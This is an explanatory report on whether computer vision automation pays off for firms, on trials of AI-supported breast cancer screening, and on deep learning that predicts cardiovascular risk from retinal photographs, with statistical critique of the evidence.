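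The paper's claim that partial automation is often the long-run outcome depends on systems remaining difficult for firms to share. Partial automation dominates when each firm builds its own system, but when one system serves the whole economy, full automation covers 95.8% of the pay for visual work and partial automation only 3.8%.

Sharing one vision system among many firms may well remain difficult. Svanberg and colleagues point out that a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound scans, although O*NET puts both under one task. Firms may refuse to share the pictures a common system would need. Someone also has to sell the service, and Svanberg and colleagues cite a 20% success rate for sales attempts in business software. Changes in lighting or background can also disrupt a defect detector, so a system trained in one factory may need expensive adjustment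 in the next. Li and colleagues treat the economy-wide figure as an upper bound.

### Better work and cheaper computing

Both models count only the wages a system saves, on the assumption that it does the job as well as a person and no better. Svanberg and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that accuracy is expensive, so a system that matches people will nearly always become worthwhile before a better one does. When they assumed that a system was worth twice as much as the worker it replaced, the share worth automating rose only from 23% to 30%.

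Doubling may be too little for inspection, where a mistake can cost far more than the time spent looking. In the invented factory with 10,000 parts, the model's mistakes cost €3,160 less than the inspector's, while the inspection took about 14 hours, or €420 at €30 an hour. A calculation based on wages would therefore miss most of the benefit. It can also overstate the benefit, since a worker can do something else when there is nothing to inspect.

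Both papers assume that computing gets 22% cheaper each year, based on a 2022 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. But most of the bakery's bill was for engineers, and cheaper processors don't reduce their pay. In Svanberg and colleagues' tests, cutting the price of computing from 34 cents an hour to 10 cents had little effect.

A fall in the cost of the whole system would matter more. Svanberg and colleagues projected that if this cost halved every year, half of visual work would be worth automating by 2026. If it fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042.

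### Models that need little training

The whole cost could fall that quickly if firms no longer had to build anything. General-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini accept pictures along with written instructions, and a firm can pay for one per call, sharing the cost of development with every other customer.

Svanberg and colleagues already assumed that firms start from a pre-trained model, but they expected most tasks to need further training. They thought general models were unlikely to displace specialised ones, because progress in general models might slow and because those models would lack private data. For example, one manufacturer they studied wanted to identify its spare parts from customers' photographs, and no outside developer would have enough pictures of those parts.

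The choice between renting and training has the same structure as the choice between a machine and a worker. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) sets the total costs of a trained object detector and a general model equal to find the break-even volume. If training a detector costs F, and each picture costs g with the general model and s with the detector, the two break even at

N* = F / (g − s)

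Labelling 100 pictures in each of 100 categories costs $10,800 on the paper's figures, and that is only part of F. When general models get cheaper, g − s shrinks and the break-even volume rises, so more firms should rent.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) calculates when a vision system is cheaper than a worker for reading standard documents such as cheques. The system can be either a text-recognition program combined with the general model GPT-4.1 or a small model that the firm trains and runs itself.

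| Documents a month | Rented general model, cost per year | Own trained model, cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $11,600 | $23,800 |
| 1,000,000 | $44,000 | $32,600 |

The two cost the same at about 439,000 documents a month. GPT-5 was slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1 but cost three times as much, so it was rarely worth the price unless the user needed the extra fields it could read.

Developing the trained model cost $15,000, less than a tenth of even the bare-bones figure for building a system. The comparison is rough, because reading cheques is an easy task to set up and the IBM figure covered a complete project in a large company. Still, it suggests that the older cost models greatly overstate the cost of some visual work. On the 2024 figures, a bakery had no chance of breaking even, but if it could check its ingredients for $11,600, the cost of reading 100,000 documents a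 month, it would save about $2,800 a year, before paying for cameras or for someone to connect them.

The trained model's coverage also dropped from 100% to 32% on a different kind of document with 36 fields, while larger models kept full coverage. A firm with many kinds of document would have to train the model for each kind or pay for a more general one.

Factory inspection is harder for general models. *Multi-View Reflective Surface Inspection via Semantic-Saliency Cross-Verification* (2026) tested several of them, without further training, on locating cracks, scratches and other flaws in 200 pictures. The best, Gemini 3.6 Flash, had an average precision of 57.1%, where a flaw counts as found if the model's box overlaps the true one enough. A factory could not rely on that model alone, although locating a flaw exactly is harder than deciding whether to reject the part.

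Specialised detectors are also starting to need less data. *AnomalyVFM* (2026) adapts a general vision network to find defects in products that were not in its training data. The adapted network beat the best earlier methods of this kind by 3.3 percentage points across nine industrial benchmarks. A manufacturer could use such a detector without first collecting pictures of its own product.

Training a vision model can still save money if the model is used enough. In *Multimodality as Supervision* (2026), researchers trained small models on data from the particular place where they would be used. These could outperform general models that cost four times as much to run. But each new place needs its own training, and the savings from running a smaller model must first cover that cost.

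Evidence from 2026 weakens the argument that small firms cannot afford computer vision, most clearly for documents. The evidence for inspection is still inconclusive, because a rented model may be cheap but not accurate enough.

### The same machine at different wages

Wages affect the result as much as the number of workers does. If bakers earn $24,000 a year instead of $48,000, the bakery needs about 440 of them, rather than about 220, before the system is worth buying. A chain with 300 bakers should therefore buy it only if it pays the higher wage. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that the machine was as accurate as the job required, but at firm level people still kept 77% of the visual work, measured by pay, because they were cheaper.

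## Reading mammograms with fewer radiologist hours

Breast radiologists are highly paid, many countries don't have enough of them, and screening takes up a lot of their time. A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. European programmes usually use double reading, in which two radiologists read each woman's mammograms separately, because one reader alone misses too many cancers. They can discuss difficult cases at a consensus meeting before they clear the woman or recall her for further tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy. Double reading in Sweden finds about five cancers per 1,000 women, so most of the mammograms that radiologists read twice are of healthy breasts.

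In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. Radiologists with AI support found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Landgrebe and Smith associate gains in both cost and quality with reinforcement learning, but reading mammograms is unlike a game because a radiologist who clears a woman may not learn for two years whether that decision was right.

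### How the AI divided the work

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of triage in which a risk score determined how many radiologists read each woman's mammograms. A commercial program called Transpara gave the scores, which ran from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score.

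| Risk score | Radiologists | Suspicious spots marked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | No |
| 8 or 9 | One | Yes |
| 10 | Two | Yes |

The program circled each suspicious spot and scored each one from 1 to 98. Radiologists could see the overall risk score from the start, but could switch on the circles only at the end of their own reading. The program also flagged about 1% of examinations as the riskiest, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

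At least one radiologist still read every examination, and radiologists made every decision to recall, so this was partial automation.

The human baseline was strong, as 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. The same radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

### What the trial found

The main results come from Hernström and colleagues and from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which reports two years of follow-up on the women.

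| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Some were visible on the mammogram and others grew later. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom radiologists did not recall. The 44% cut in readings had already appeared in an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women.

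Out of 1,000 women with cancer, screening with AI would find the cancer in 805, compared with 738 for standard double reading. This would reduce missed cancers by about a quarter, from 262 to 195.

The Swedish trial counted readings rather than hours, so the time saved has to be estimated. In a German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations that an AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others, or about 50 seconds overall. At that speed, the 48,444 readings saved in Sweden come to about 670 hours. At an invented rate of €150 per radiologist hour, that saves about €1.90 per woman. Software that costs more than this would not pay for itself in reading time alone, though it might if finding cancers early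 makes treatment cheaper. Hernström and colleagues say that a full economic analysis is under way. For now, the saving in radiologists' work is much better established than a saving in money.

### What "non-inferior" means

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The researchers designed the trial to test non-inferiority, meaning whether the new method could be worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so when the interval cancer rate with AI was divided by the rate without it, the upper end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.20. To show that AI was better, it would have had to be below 1.00.

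The estimate was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly passed the non-inferiority test, but the 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The rates imply 93 interval cancers with standard reading and 82 with AI, though the data are compatible with a true AI figure between about 60 and 110. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, called the reduction a clinically relevant improvement in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). That claim is too strong, because the difference could easily be due to chance.

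A screening programme that is short of radiologists may need only non-inferiority, since it would get similar protection from little more than half the readings. It would still have to judge whether a possible 18% rise in interval cancers is an acceptable risk. The evidence that AI improved quality comes from the secondary outcomes, where the differences in sensitivity and in the number of cancers found at screening were both statistically significant.

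### Half a million women in Germany

Eisemann and colleagues' study, known as PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between 2021 and 2023. Its 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use software from the Berlin company Vara, so the study was not randomised. Some Vara employees were co-authors.

Vara's networks were trained by supervised learning on more than two million images, with labels from radiologists' reports and annotations as well as biopsies. The software tagged more than half of examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" that alerted radiologists when they cleared an examination it had rated highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the verdict or keep it. Two radiologists still read every examination, so the study did not test using fewer readings.

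Radiologists detected cancer in 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%, and recalls were about the same. These figures depend on a statistical correction. Some radiologists used Vara's viewer for the examinations tagged as normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left the comparison group with more of the suspicious cases. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to give the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given the pair of radiologists and the AI's tag. Before the correction, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and recalls were higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Several alternative corrections gave similar results. MASAI did not need a correction because it assigned women to the two groups at random.

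Other studies have found smaller gains. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about a million examinations, including MASAI's interim results, and found that screening with AI detected almost exactly as many cancers as conventional reading (a ratio of 1.01). But most of these studies simulated the use of AI on old mammograms. Women whom only the AI would have flagged had not been recalled for a biopsy at the time, so such studies can easily undercount the extra cancers that AI would detect.

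### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. The main worry is in situ cancers, in which abnormal cells have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so.

The types of cancer found in MASAI are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers in the AI group, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Each group had three of the lowest-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless, and about half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade. The *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, says the results suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. However, the lowest-grade invasive cancers increased the most of any invasive grade, from 67 to 100.

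PRAIM's results are more concerning. Detection of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while detection of invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the extra cancers detected were therefore in situ.

Most of the 76 extra cancers found at screening in MASAI's AI group probably either grew slowly enough to wait for a later screening or would never have caused symptoms. Two randomised groups of this size should have had about the same number of cancers to begin with, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. The rise in sensitivity therefore overstates the benefit somewhat, because an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success.

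There is some direct evidence that AI can detect cancers earlier. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI on old British mammograms from women whose later history was known (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). The AI flagged 25% of the cancers that radiologists had missed and that appeared before the next screening, and 25% of those found at the next screening three years later. If most of the extra cancers found in MASAI would otherwise have been found later, the AI group should have fewer cancers at later screenings.

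### How far radiologists rely on the AI

A radiologist who trusts the software too much may miss a cancer that the software missed, or recall a healthy woman because it circled something harmless. MASAI's designers hid the circles at first but deliberately showed the risk scores. They hoped for what Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias", in which radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The designers were using the same shift in decision threshold that causes inspectors to miss rare defects.

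Radiologists often overruled the AI. In MASAI they recalled only 38.9% of the women whom the AI flagged as extra-high risk, despite instructions to recall all but obvious false alarms. In PRAIM they accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw, and these led to 204 cancer diagnoses. It is not yet known how many of the rejected alerts were cancers.

The AI's "normal" tag may be riskier than its alerts, because it could make radiologists less careful. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group, or 13 per 100,000. In the comparison group, where radiologists reported without the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the AI had classed as normal, or 23 per 100,000. This evidence is weak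 because the numbers are small and radiologists chose when to use the AI. Any cancers missed because of the tag were also far fewer than the 204 found through the alerts.

Radiologists' reliance on the software may also change with experience. Cancer detection in MASAI was 20% higher with AI in the interim analysis and 29% higher in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to use the software better and come to trust it more.

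### A machine or a team

In MASAI, radiologists who had AI did better than radiologists who didn't, but the trial didn't test the AI alone. Its results also can't separate the effects of the scores, the circles and the choice of which images got a second reader. The trial tested only one AI system with one make of mammography machine, in one country.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study included in Sossavi and colleagues' review, comes closer to testing the AI alone. Two radiologists and an AI read mammograms from the same 55,581 women, so the researchers could calculate what different combinations of readers would have found.

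| Readers | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 2.93% |
| AI alone | 4.43 | 1.55% |
| One radiologist and AI | 4.70 | 2.80% |
| Two radiologists and AI | 4.84 | 3.10% |

The AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists, with roughly half the recalls. The AI and one radiologist together would find 27 more cancers per 100,000 women than the AI alone, but would also recall 1,250 more women. Which approach is better depends on how many unnecessary recalls are acceptable for each additional cancer found.

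Google's AI also did well alone on 115,973 old British examinations. It found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, though it would have recalled 6.5% of women instead of 5.5%. (Both sensitivities are lower than MASAI's because Kelly and colleagues also counted cancers found at the next screening as missed.) They then ran the system on new patients at two London screening services, without letting it affect anyone's care. It flagged 11.3% of women at one and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers had set the threshold using images from 2016, and the images from 2023 were different enough to make it unsuitable, an example of distribution shift. A new threshold lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%, still well above the radiologists'.

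In a Spanish trial reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), AI cleared low-risk examinations without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Among 31,301 women, this reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. Recalls rose by 14.8%, so the strategy failed the trial's non-inferiority test on that measure. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a British trial of 700,000 women is testing whether software can replace the second reader.

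## Predicting heart disease from photographs of the retina

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict smoking and several other risk factors for heart disease from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors don't examine these photographs to find out whether a patient smokes. Landgrebe and Smith chose this study, which appeared in a journal in 2018, as their example of a machine that is more effective than people.

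Doctors can see small blood vessels in the retina without surgery, and earlier studies had linked the width and twisting of those vessels to heart disease. A photograph is also quick and painless, whereas the usual risk calculators need a cholesterol test. Poplin and colleagues cite an American heart registry in which fewer than 30% of patients had all the data for a ten-year risk score, mostly because cholesterol values were missing.

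### Age, sex, smoking and blood pressure

Poplin and colleagues trained their models on almost 1.8 million photographs from 284,335 people. Of these people, 48,101 came from UK Biobank, a long-term study of British volunteers who joined between the ages of 40 and 69, and 236,234 came from EyePACS, an American service that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. The researchers then tested the models on 12,026 other UK Biobank participants and 999 other EyePACS patients. About 90% of the UK Biobank test group were white and few had diabetes, while most of the EyePACS test group were Hispanic and diabetic.

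The network was Inception-v3, an existing design for images with 22 million parameters. The labels came from questionnaires, blood tests and blood pressure readings. One model predicted sex and smoking, and another predicted numerical risk factors, such as age. To keep the models from memorising the training photographs, the researchers ended training when performance on a separate set of photographs stopped improving. They also averaged the predictions of ten networks.

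These results are for the UK Biobank test group. The baseline for age, blood pressure and body mass index is the error from guessing the group's average for everyone.

| | Measure | Network | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Average error | 3.26 years | 7.06 years |
| Systolic blood pressure | Average error | 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg |
| Body mass index | Average error | 3.29 | 3.62 |
| Sex | AUC | 0.97 | 0.50 |
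| Current smoker | AUC | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The results for age and sex were almost the same in the EyePACS group, despite the differences between the populations. The blood pressure result is much weaker than it may look. Unlike a cuff reading, predicted pressure rose with real pressure only up to about 150 mmHg and then levelled off, so the predictions were least informative for the people with the highest readings.

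A clinic has better ways to learn every item in the table. Age and sex are in the patient's records, and the patient can say whether they smoke. The network found information that people did not know was in the photographs, but that does not mean it gives doctors better information than they already have.

### Why eye doctors could not tell men from women

An eye doctor who already knows a patient's sex has no reason to look for it in the retina. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) reports that clinicians did not know of any distinct differences between male and female retinas. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of photographs, each with one man's eye and one woman's, and asked them to pick the man's. The ophthalmologists were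 right 51.6% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Thirty-one people who had never worked with such photographs scored 52.0%.

The differences are also very small. Delavari and colleagues used software to count nodes, roughly the points where vessels branch or end, in one set of 400 photographs. The average was 349 in men's eyes and 333 in women's, with a standard deviation of about 55 within each sex. If the counts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man has more nodes than a randomly chosen woman only about 58% of the time. A doctor would have to count more than 300 nodes per eye to guess a patient's sex slightly better than chance. A network can combine many weak cues like this.

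To look for some of the cues, Delavari and colleagues trained their own network to predict sex, using about 3,300 retinal photographs. Heatmaps marked the areas that most affected its answer, mainly the vessels and the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers also altered photographs step by step until the network rated them as more male or more female. The "male" versions developed thick tubes that looked like vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges.

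From these pictures the researchers formed 14 hypotheses, for example that men have a larger optic disc or a darker area around it. They measured all 14 features in 100 new photographs, and nine differed between the sexes as predicted. They then measured those nine in 400 more photographs, and five differed as predicted again. Men's retinal vessels were longer in total, had more nodes and more branches, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around their optic discs was darker.

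The difference in nodes fell from almost a full standard deviation in the first 100 photographs to 0.3 in the next 400. The difference in optic disc size fell from 0.7 to 0.1 and was no longer significant. The second check was useful because when researchers test many features on a small sample, those that pass tend to do so partly by chance.

Finally, Delavari and colleagues explained the features to the ophthalmologists and gave them 50 practice pairs with the right answers, which took about 15 minutes. The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9%. The people without medical experience improved just as much, to 66.2%, so years of examining retinas gave the doctors no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with sorting day-old chicks by sex. Professionals take years to learn that by experience, but beginners can do it well once someone has shown them what to look for.

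The AUC also measures performance at picking the man from a pair, so the scores are roughly comparable. Delavari and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.66 on one set of test photographs and 0.73 on another. They suggest that people may have learned everything that could be learned from the network. That is possible for their small network, but Poplin and colleagues' network reached 0.97, so doctors still have no usable description of most of the difference between male and female retinas. The experiment also had no group that practised with the right answers without being told about the features, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone.

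One missing cue may lie in the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The model in the 2021 study was 85.4% accurate on healthy eyes from an outside clinic and 69.4% accurate on eyes with foveal disease. Delavari and colleagues had only one hypothesis about the fovea, that the vessel-free zone around it is larger in women, and it failed their second check.

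### What "hypothesis-based" means

In the retinal study, people chose what to predict and the network found the features to predict it from. Landgrebe and Smith call this type of success "hypothesis-based pattern identification", though the phrase suggests that people propose a pattern and the machine looks for it. Poplin and colleagues had reason to expect signs of high blood pressure in the eye, but they did not tell the network to measure the width of the vessels or any other feature. They contrast their approach with the traditional one, in which researchers notice an association and then design an experiment to test it.

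The word "hypothesis" fits the prediction of sex even less well, because the only hypothesis was that something in the picture might predict the label. Studies using a different kind of scan had found small differences in thickness between men's and women's retinas, but the network was not used to test a theory about photographs. Sex was probably among the targets because risk calculators use it and both databases recorded it.

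*Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* argues that supervised learning is limited to finding what human experts define in advance. This is partly right, because experts define the label, and a network trained to predict blood pressure will not detect an unexpected sign of kidney disease. But the network may well use a sign of high blood pressure that no expert has described.

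Delavari and colleagues' 14 statements were hypotheses in the ordinary sense, because each made a specific claim about eyes that could turn out to be false. Nine failed one of the two checks. People wrote the statements after the network had learned the pattern, then tested them without the network. "Target-based" would therefore describe what the network did more accurately. It also makes the limit on generality easier to see, because someone still had to decide which labels were worth predicting and collect them for hundreds of thousands of people.

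Heatmaps alone do not give a doctor a hypothesis. In the study by Poplin and colleagues, three ophthalmologists who were not told what each model predicted judged that the heatmaps highlighted vessels in 98% of cases for systolic blood pressure and 95% for age. This is reassuring, but a highlighted vessel could matter because of its width, colour or shape. The heatmaps also came from smaller and less accurate networks than those that produced the main results.

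### When the network is really predicting age or sex

A network can predict a label indirectly, from something related to it. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, and a network can estimate age from a retinal photograph to within about three years. A network that had learned nothing about blood pressure except its link with age would therefore still predict blood pressure better than guessing would. This is called confounding, and it matters because a doctor already knows the patient's age.

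Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, looked for it in 3,000 participants in the Qatar Biobank, with four photographs each. They included sex hormones among the targets so that they could see how much a network relied on sex. Their measure was R², the share of the variation between people that a model explains:

R² = 1 − (model's squared errors) / (squared errors from guessing the average)

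Suppose two women have testosterone levels of 1 and 3, and two men have levels of 16 and 20. The average is 10, and predicting it for everyone gives squared errors of 81, 49, 36 and 100, which add up to 266. A model that can detect only sex predicts 2 for each woman and 18 for each man. Its squared errors add up to 10, so R² is 1 − 10/266, or 0.96. Among the men alone, the model predicts their average both times, so R² is zero. The high overall R² makes the model look like an excellent test for testosterone, even though it can't distinguish one man's level from the other's.

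Something similar happened with the real data. Gerrits and colleagues trained separate networks on photographs of everyone, of women only and of men only. The single-sex networks had fewer photographs, so for a fair comparison the researchers also trained a network on a random half of all the photographs.

| R² | Everyone | Random half | Women only | Men only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
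| Testosterone | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Relative fat mass | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

The network trained to predict testosterone was almost entirely predicting sex. The age predictions did not depend on sex at all. The blood pressure results are harder to interpret, since the network did better among women than on the random half of the data, and worse among men. Sex cannot fully explain the blood pressure predictions, but age could still explain a large part of them. When Gerrits and colleagues divided their test group by age, R² for systolic pressure was between 0.23 and 0.30 in the three younger groups and only 0.04 in people over 50. Some drop is inevitable, because people of similar age differ less in whatever depends on age, but 0.04 is very low, and high blood pressure is common in people over 50.

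The researchers also predicted each risk factor with a simple formula that used only the person's real age and sex. The network predicted blood pressure better than the formula did, so the photographs probably hold some information about it that age and sex do not. The formula did better for testosterone and relative fat mass.

### Heart attacks within five years

The risk factors matter because they help to predict heart disease, so Poplin and colleagues also trained a model to predict major cardiac events, such as heart attacks, directly from the photographs. Only UK Biobank had the necessary records, and its volunteers were fairly healthy. Of 11,835 people in the test group with no earlier event, 105 had one within five years. (The preprint's text gives 150, but its table gives 105, as does a later review.)

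| Predictor | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0.55 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Sex | 0.57 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Body mass index | 0.62 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Age | 0.66 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.66 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Photograph | 0.70 | 0.65–0.74 |
| All five risk factors | 0.72 | 0.68–0.76 |
| All five and photograph | 0.73 | 0.69–0.77 |
| SCORE | 0.72 | 0.67–0.76 |
| SCORE and photograph | 0.72 | 0.67–0.76 |

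SCORE is a European risk calculator that normally uses age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. The photograph did about as well as SCORE, and combining the two brought no measurable improvement over SCORE alone. The photograph did only slightly better than age alone, and the two intervals overlap. Since the photograph also reveals age and sex, and something about smoking and blood pressure, much of its 0.70 may come from risk factors that SCORE already uses. SCORE was also at a disadvantage because UK Biobank had no cholesterol results at the time, so the calculator must have worked without them.

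With only 105 events, the study could have missed a small benefit. The confidence interval around an AUC shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of events, so halving its width would take about 420 events. The model also had little to learn from, since its training data included only about 500 events.

Landgrebe and Smith's example of higher effectiveness may be more useful as an example of what they would call efficiency. People do not predict heart attacks by looking at retinas, and the method doctors do use was at least as good, so it is hard to say that deep learning was more effective than people. But a photograph might allow equally good predictions without a blood test.

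### Newer models and larger samples

Reti-CVD, made by the South Korean company Mediwhale, is one of the most thoroughly tested retinal models. Its developers trained it on retinal photographs, using CT measurements of calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of artery disease, as the labels. Many people with this calcium never have a heart attack.

Tseng, Rim and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a deep-learning-based retinal biomarker (Reti-CVD)*, tested the model on 48,260 UK Biobank participants. Over about 11 years, 2,766 of them had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, 26 times as many events as in Poplin and colleagues' test. Adding Reti-CVD to QRISK3, the calculator British doctors use, raised the C-statistic (a version of the AUC that allows for when events happen) from 0.682 to 0.696 in people not taking statins. In participants aged 40 to 64, it rose from 0.650 to 0.674.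 Both gains are statistically significant, but the first gain, 0.014, means that the combined score correctly ranks only 14 more pairs of people per thousand than QRISK3 alone.

Reti-CVD's ratings clearly partly reflect age and sex. The people it rated as low risk averaged 51 years old and 34% were men, while those it rated as high risk averaged 64 and 69% were men. Tseng and colleagues report that Reti-CVD combined with age and sex scored 0.699, better than QRISK3 alone. But they give no score for age and sex without the photograph, so we can't tell how much of the 0.699 the photograph contributed.

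The most useful result concerned people just below the treatment threshold. British guidelines recommend offering a statin when a person's ten-year risk, calculated with QRISK3, is 10% or more. Among people who scored between 7.5% and 10% and were not taking statins, those rated high risk by Reti-CVD turned out to have a ten-year risk of 11.5%. Reti-CVD seemed to identify people whom QRISK3 had wrongly placed below the threshold. However, Tseng and colleagues had chosen Reti-CVD's cut-offs for high and low risk using the same participants.

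*Retinal AI risk stratification and cardiovascular event yield across QRISK3 categories* (Thakur, Seo and colleagues, 2026) used cut-offs fixed in advance. Most of the team work for Mediwhale, yet the results are less favourable than those from 2023. In 49,611 UK Biobank participants who were not taking drugs to lower cholesterol, Reti-CVD alone predicted cardiovascular events about as well as QRISK3. But the 8,215 people whom Reti-CVD rated as high risk and QRISK3 put below 10% had an event rate of 7.7%, so the Reti-CVD rating would not have justified giving the group statins. This does not clearly contradict the earlier finding, because the new cut-off put 37% of people in the high-risk group instead of 5%, and a broader group has a lower average risk.

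A doctor could also treat only the people rated high risk by both methods. Of those, 14.1% had an event within ten years, compared with 12.1% of everyone with a QRISK3 score of 10% or more. But the smaller group accounted for only 41% of all events, compared with 58% for the QRISK3 group.

Predicting heart disease from retinal photographs may be most practical for people with diabetes, because in Britain they already have their retinas photographed regularly to check for eye disease. Syed, Trucco and colleagues (2025), in *Deep-learning prediction of cardiovascular outcomes from routine retinal images*, trained a model on such photographs from Scotland and tested it on 1,241 people with type 2 diabetes, 288 of whom had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease within ten years. The model had the same AUC as the standard American risk calculator.

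| | Calculator | Photograph alone | Calculator alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | SCORE | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Tseng and colleagues, people not on statins | QRISK3 | 0.624 | 0.682 | 0.696 |
| Syed and colleagues | American | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.728, with a genetic score |
| Thakur and colleagues | QRISK3 | 0.64 | 0.65 | Not given |

The rows come from different populations and periods, so only comparisons within a row are very informative. The photograph alone did not do better than the calculator in any row. The largest combined improvement in the table, to 0.728 in Syed and colleagues' study, also includes a score based on the person's genes, so it cannot all be attributed to the photograph. The photograph still predicted events after they adjusted for the calculator and the genetic score, which suggests that it holds some additional information.

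A claim of "similar discrimination" to a calculator can also mean very little. In *Retinal photographs to predict life's essential 8 for cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026), Zhao, Yong and colleagues trained a network to predict a health score based on diet, exercise, sleep and five other factors. The predicted scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the real ones, yet they seemed to predict deaths and cardiovascular events about as well as the American calculator. However, every model in the comparison also included age, sex, income and education, which could account for most of the similarity. People with higher predicted scores still had somewhat fewer cardiovascular events after Zhao and colleagues adjusted for those four factors and the real health score, which is better evidence that the photographs help.

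*Prediction of cardiovascular markers and diseases using retinal fundus images* (Li, Isaksen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 24 studies, only five of which compared their model with an established risk calculator. Four of the five reported some improvement from adding the photographs. The two follow-up studies other than Poplin's and Tseng's found gains of about 0.03, slightly larger than Reti-CVD's. The later research makes a small benefit more likely than Poplin and colleagues' table did.

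### The CLAiR trial

The American College of Cardiology's *With Help from AI, Eye Images Offer Window into Cardiovascular Risk* (2026) reports the results of the first American trial of CLAiR, which researchers presented in March 2026. CLAiR, made by the company Toku, estimates from a retinal photograph whether a person's ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke is at least 7.5%, the level at which American doctors commonly consider statins. The researchers recruited 874 people aged 40 to 75 at ten eye clinics and primary care practices. None had known artery disease or took drugs to lower cholesterol. Toku funded the trial. The trial's lead author, Michael McConnell, is Toku's chief health officer and was one of Poplin's co-authors.

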